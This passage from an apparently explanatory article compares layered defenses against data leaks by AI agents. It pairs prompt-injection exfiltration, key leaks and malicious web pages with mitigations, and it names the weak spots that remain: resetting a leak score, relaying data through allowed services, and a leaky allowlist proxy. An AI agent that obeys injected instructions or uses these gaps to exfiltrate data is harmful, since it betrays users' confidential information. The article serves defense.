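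The estimate also tends to be too low, so more than 10 bits may have leaked when the total is 10. An attacker can reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company stores the total between sessions. Like the rest of the prototype, the score doesn't cover tool-call arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking before the tool runs.

### Which layers to combine

The table matches some of the leaks to the measure most likely to stop each one.

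| Leak | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An agent prints or sends a key | Credential broker | Misuse of the access the key gives |
| An injected instruction sends data to an unknown server | Destination allowlist | Permitted services that relay data |
| A malicious web page reaches private mail | Separate sessions | Strangers' messages in the inbox |
| An agent publishes private work | No permission to publish | Public places the agent has to use |
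| A confidential summary goes to the wrong colleague | Confidentiality labels and an informed approval | Wrong labels and tired reviewers |
| An intruder copies prompts at the model's provider | Masking data before the model call | Anything the model has to read |

The Australian Signals Directorate document, issued by six agencies, also recommends several layers of defense. It advises overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, separate agents for separate functions, and data-loss prevention tuned to agents. It also advises having a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as network egress. Asking about every web request would soon produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured. A more workable way to follow this advice is to allow routine destinations and ask about new ones, as Claude Code's sandbox does. The sandbox cut permission prompts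 by 84%, but a user can still permanently allow a bad destination.

Anthropic recommends starting with hard limits on files and networks, then using the model's training and classifiers to catch what gets past those limits. It also advises using established isolation software where possible. The standard components it used did not fail, but the Cowork files leaked through an allowlist proxy that it wrote itself.

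Neither document reports a test of the whole combination. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. By that standard, a company shouldn't yet connect the mail assistant to an inbox that contains the layoffs email.
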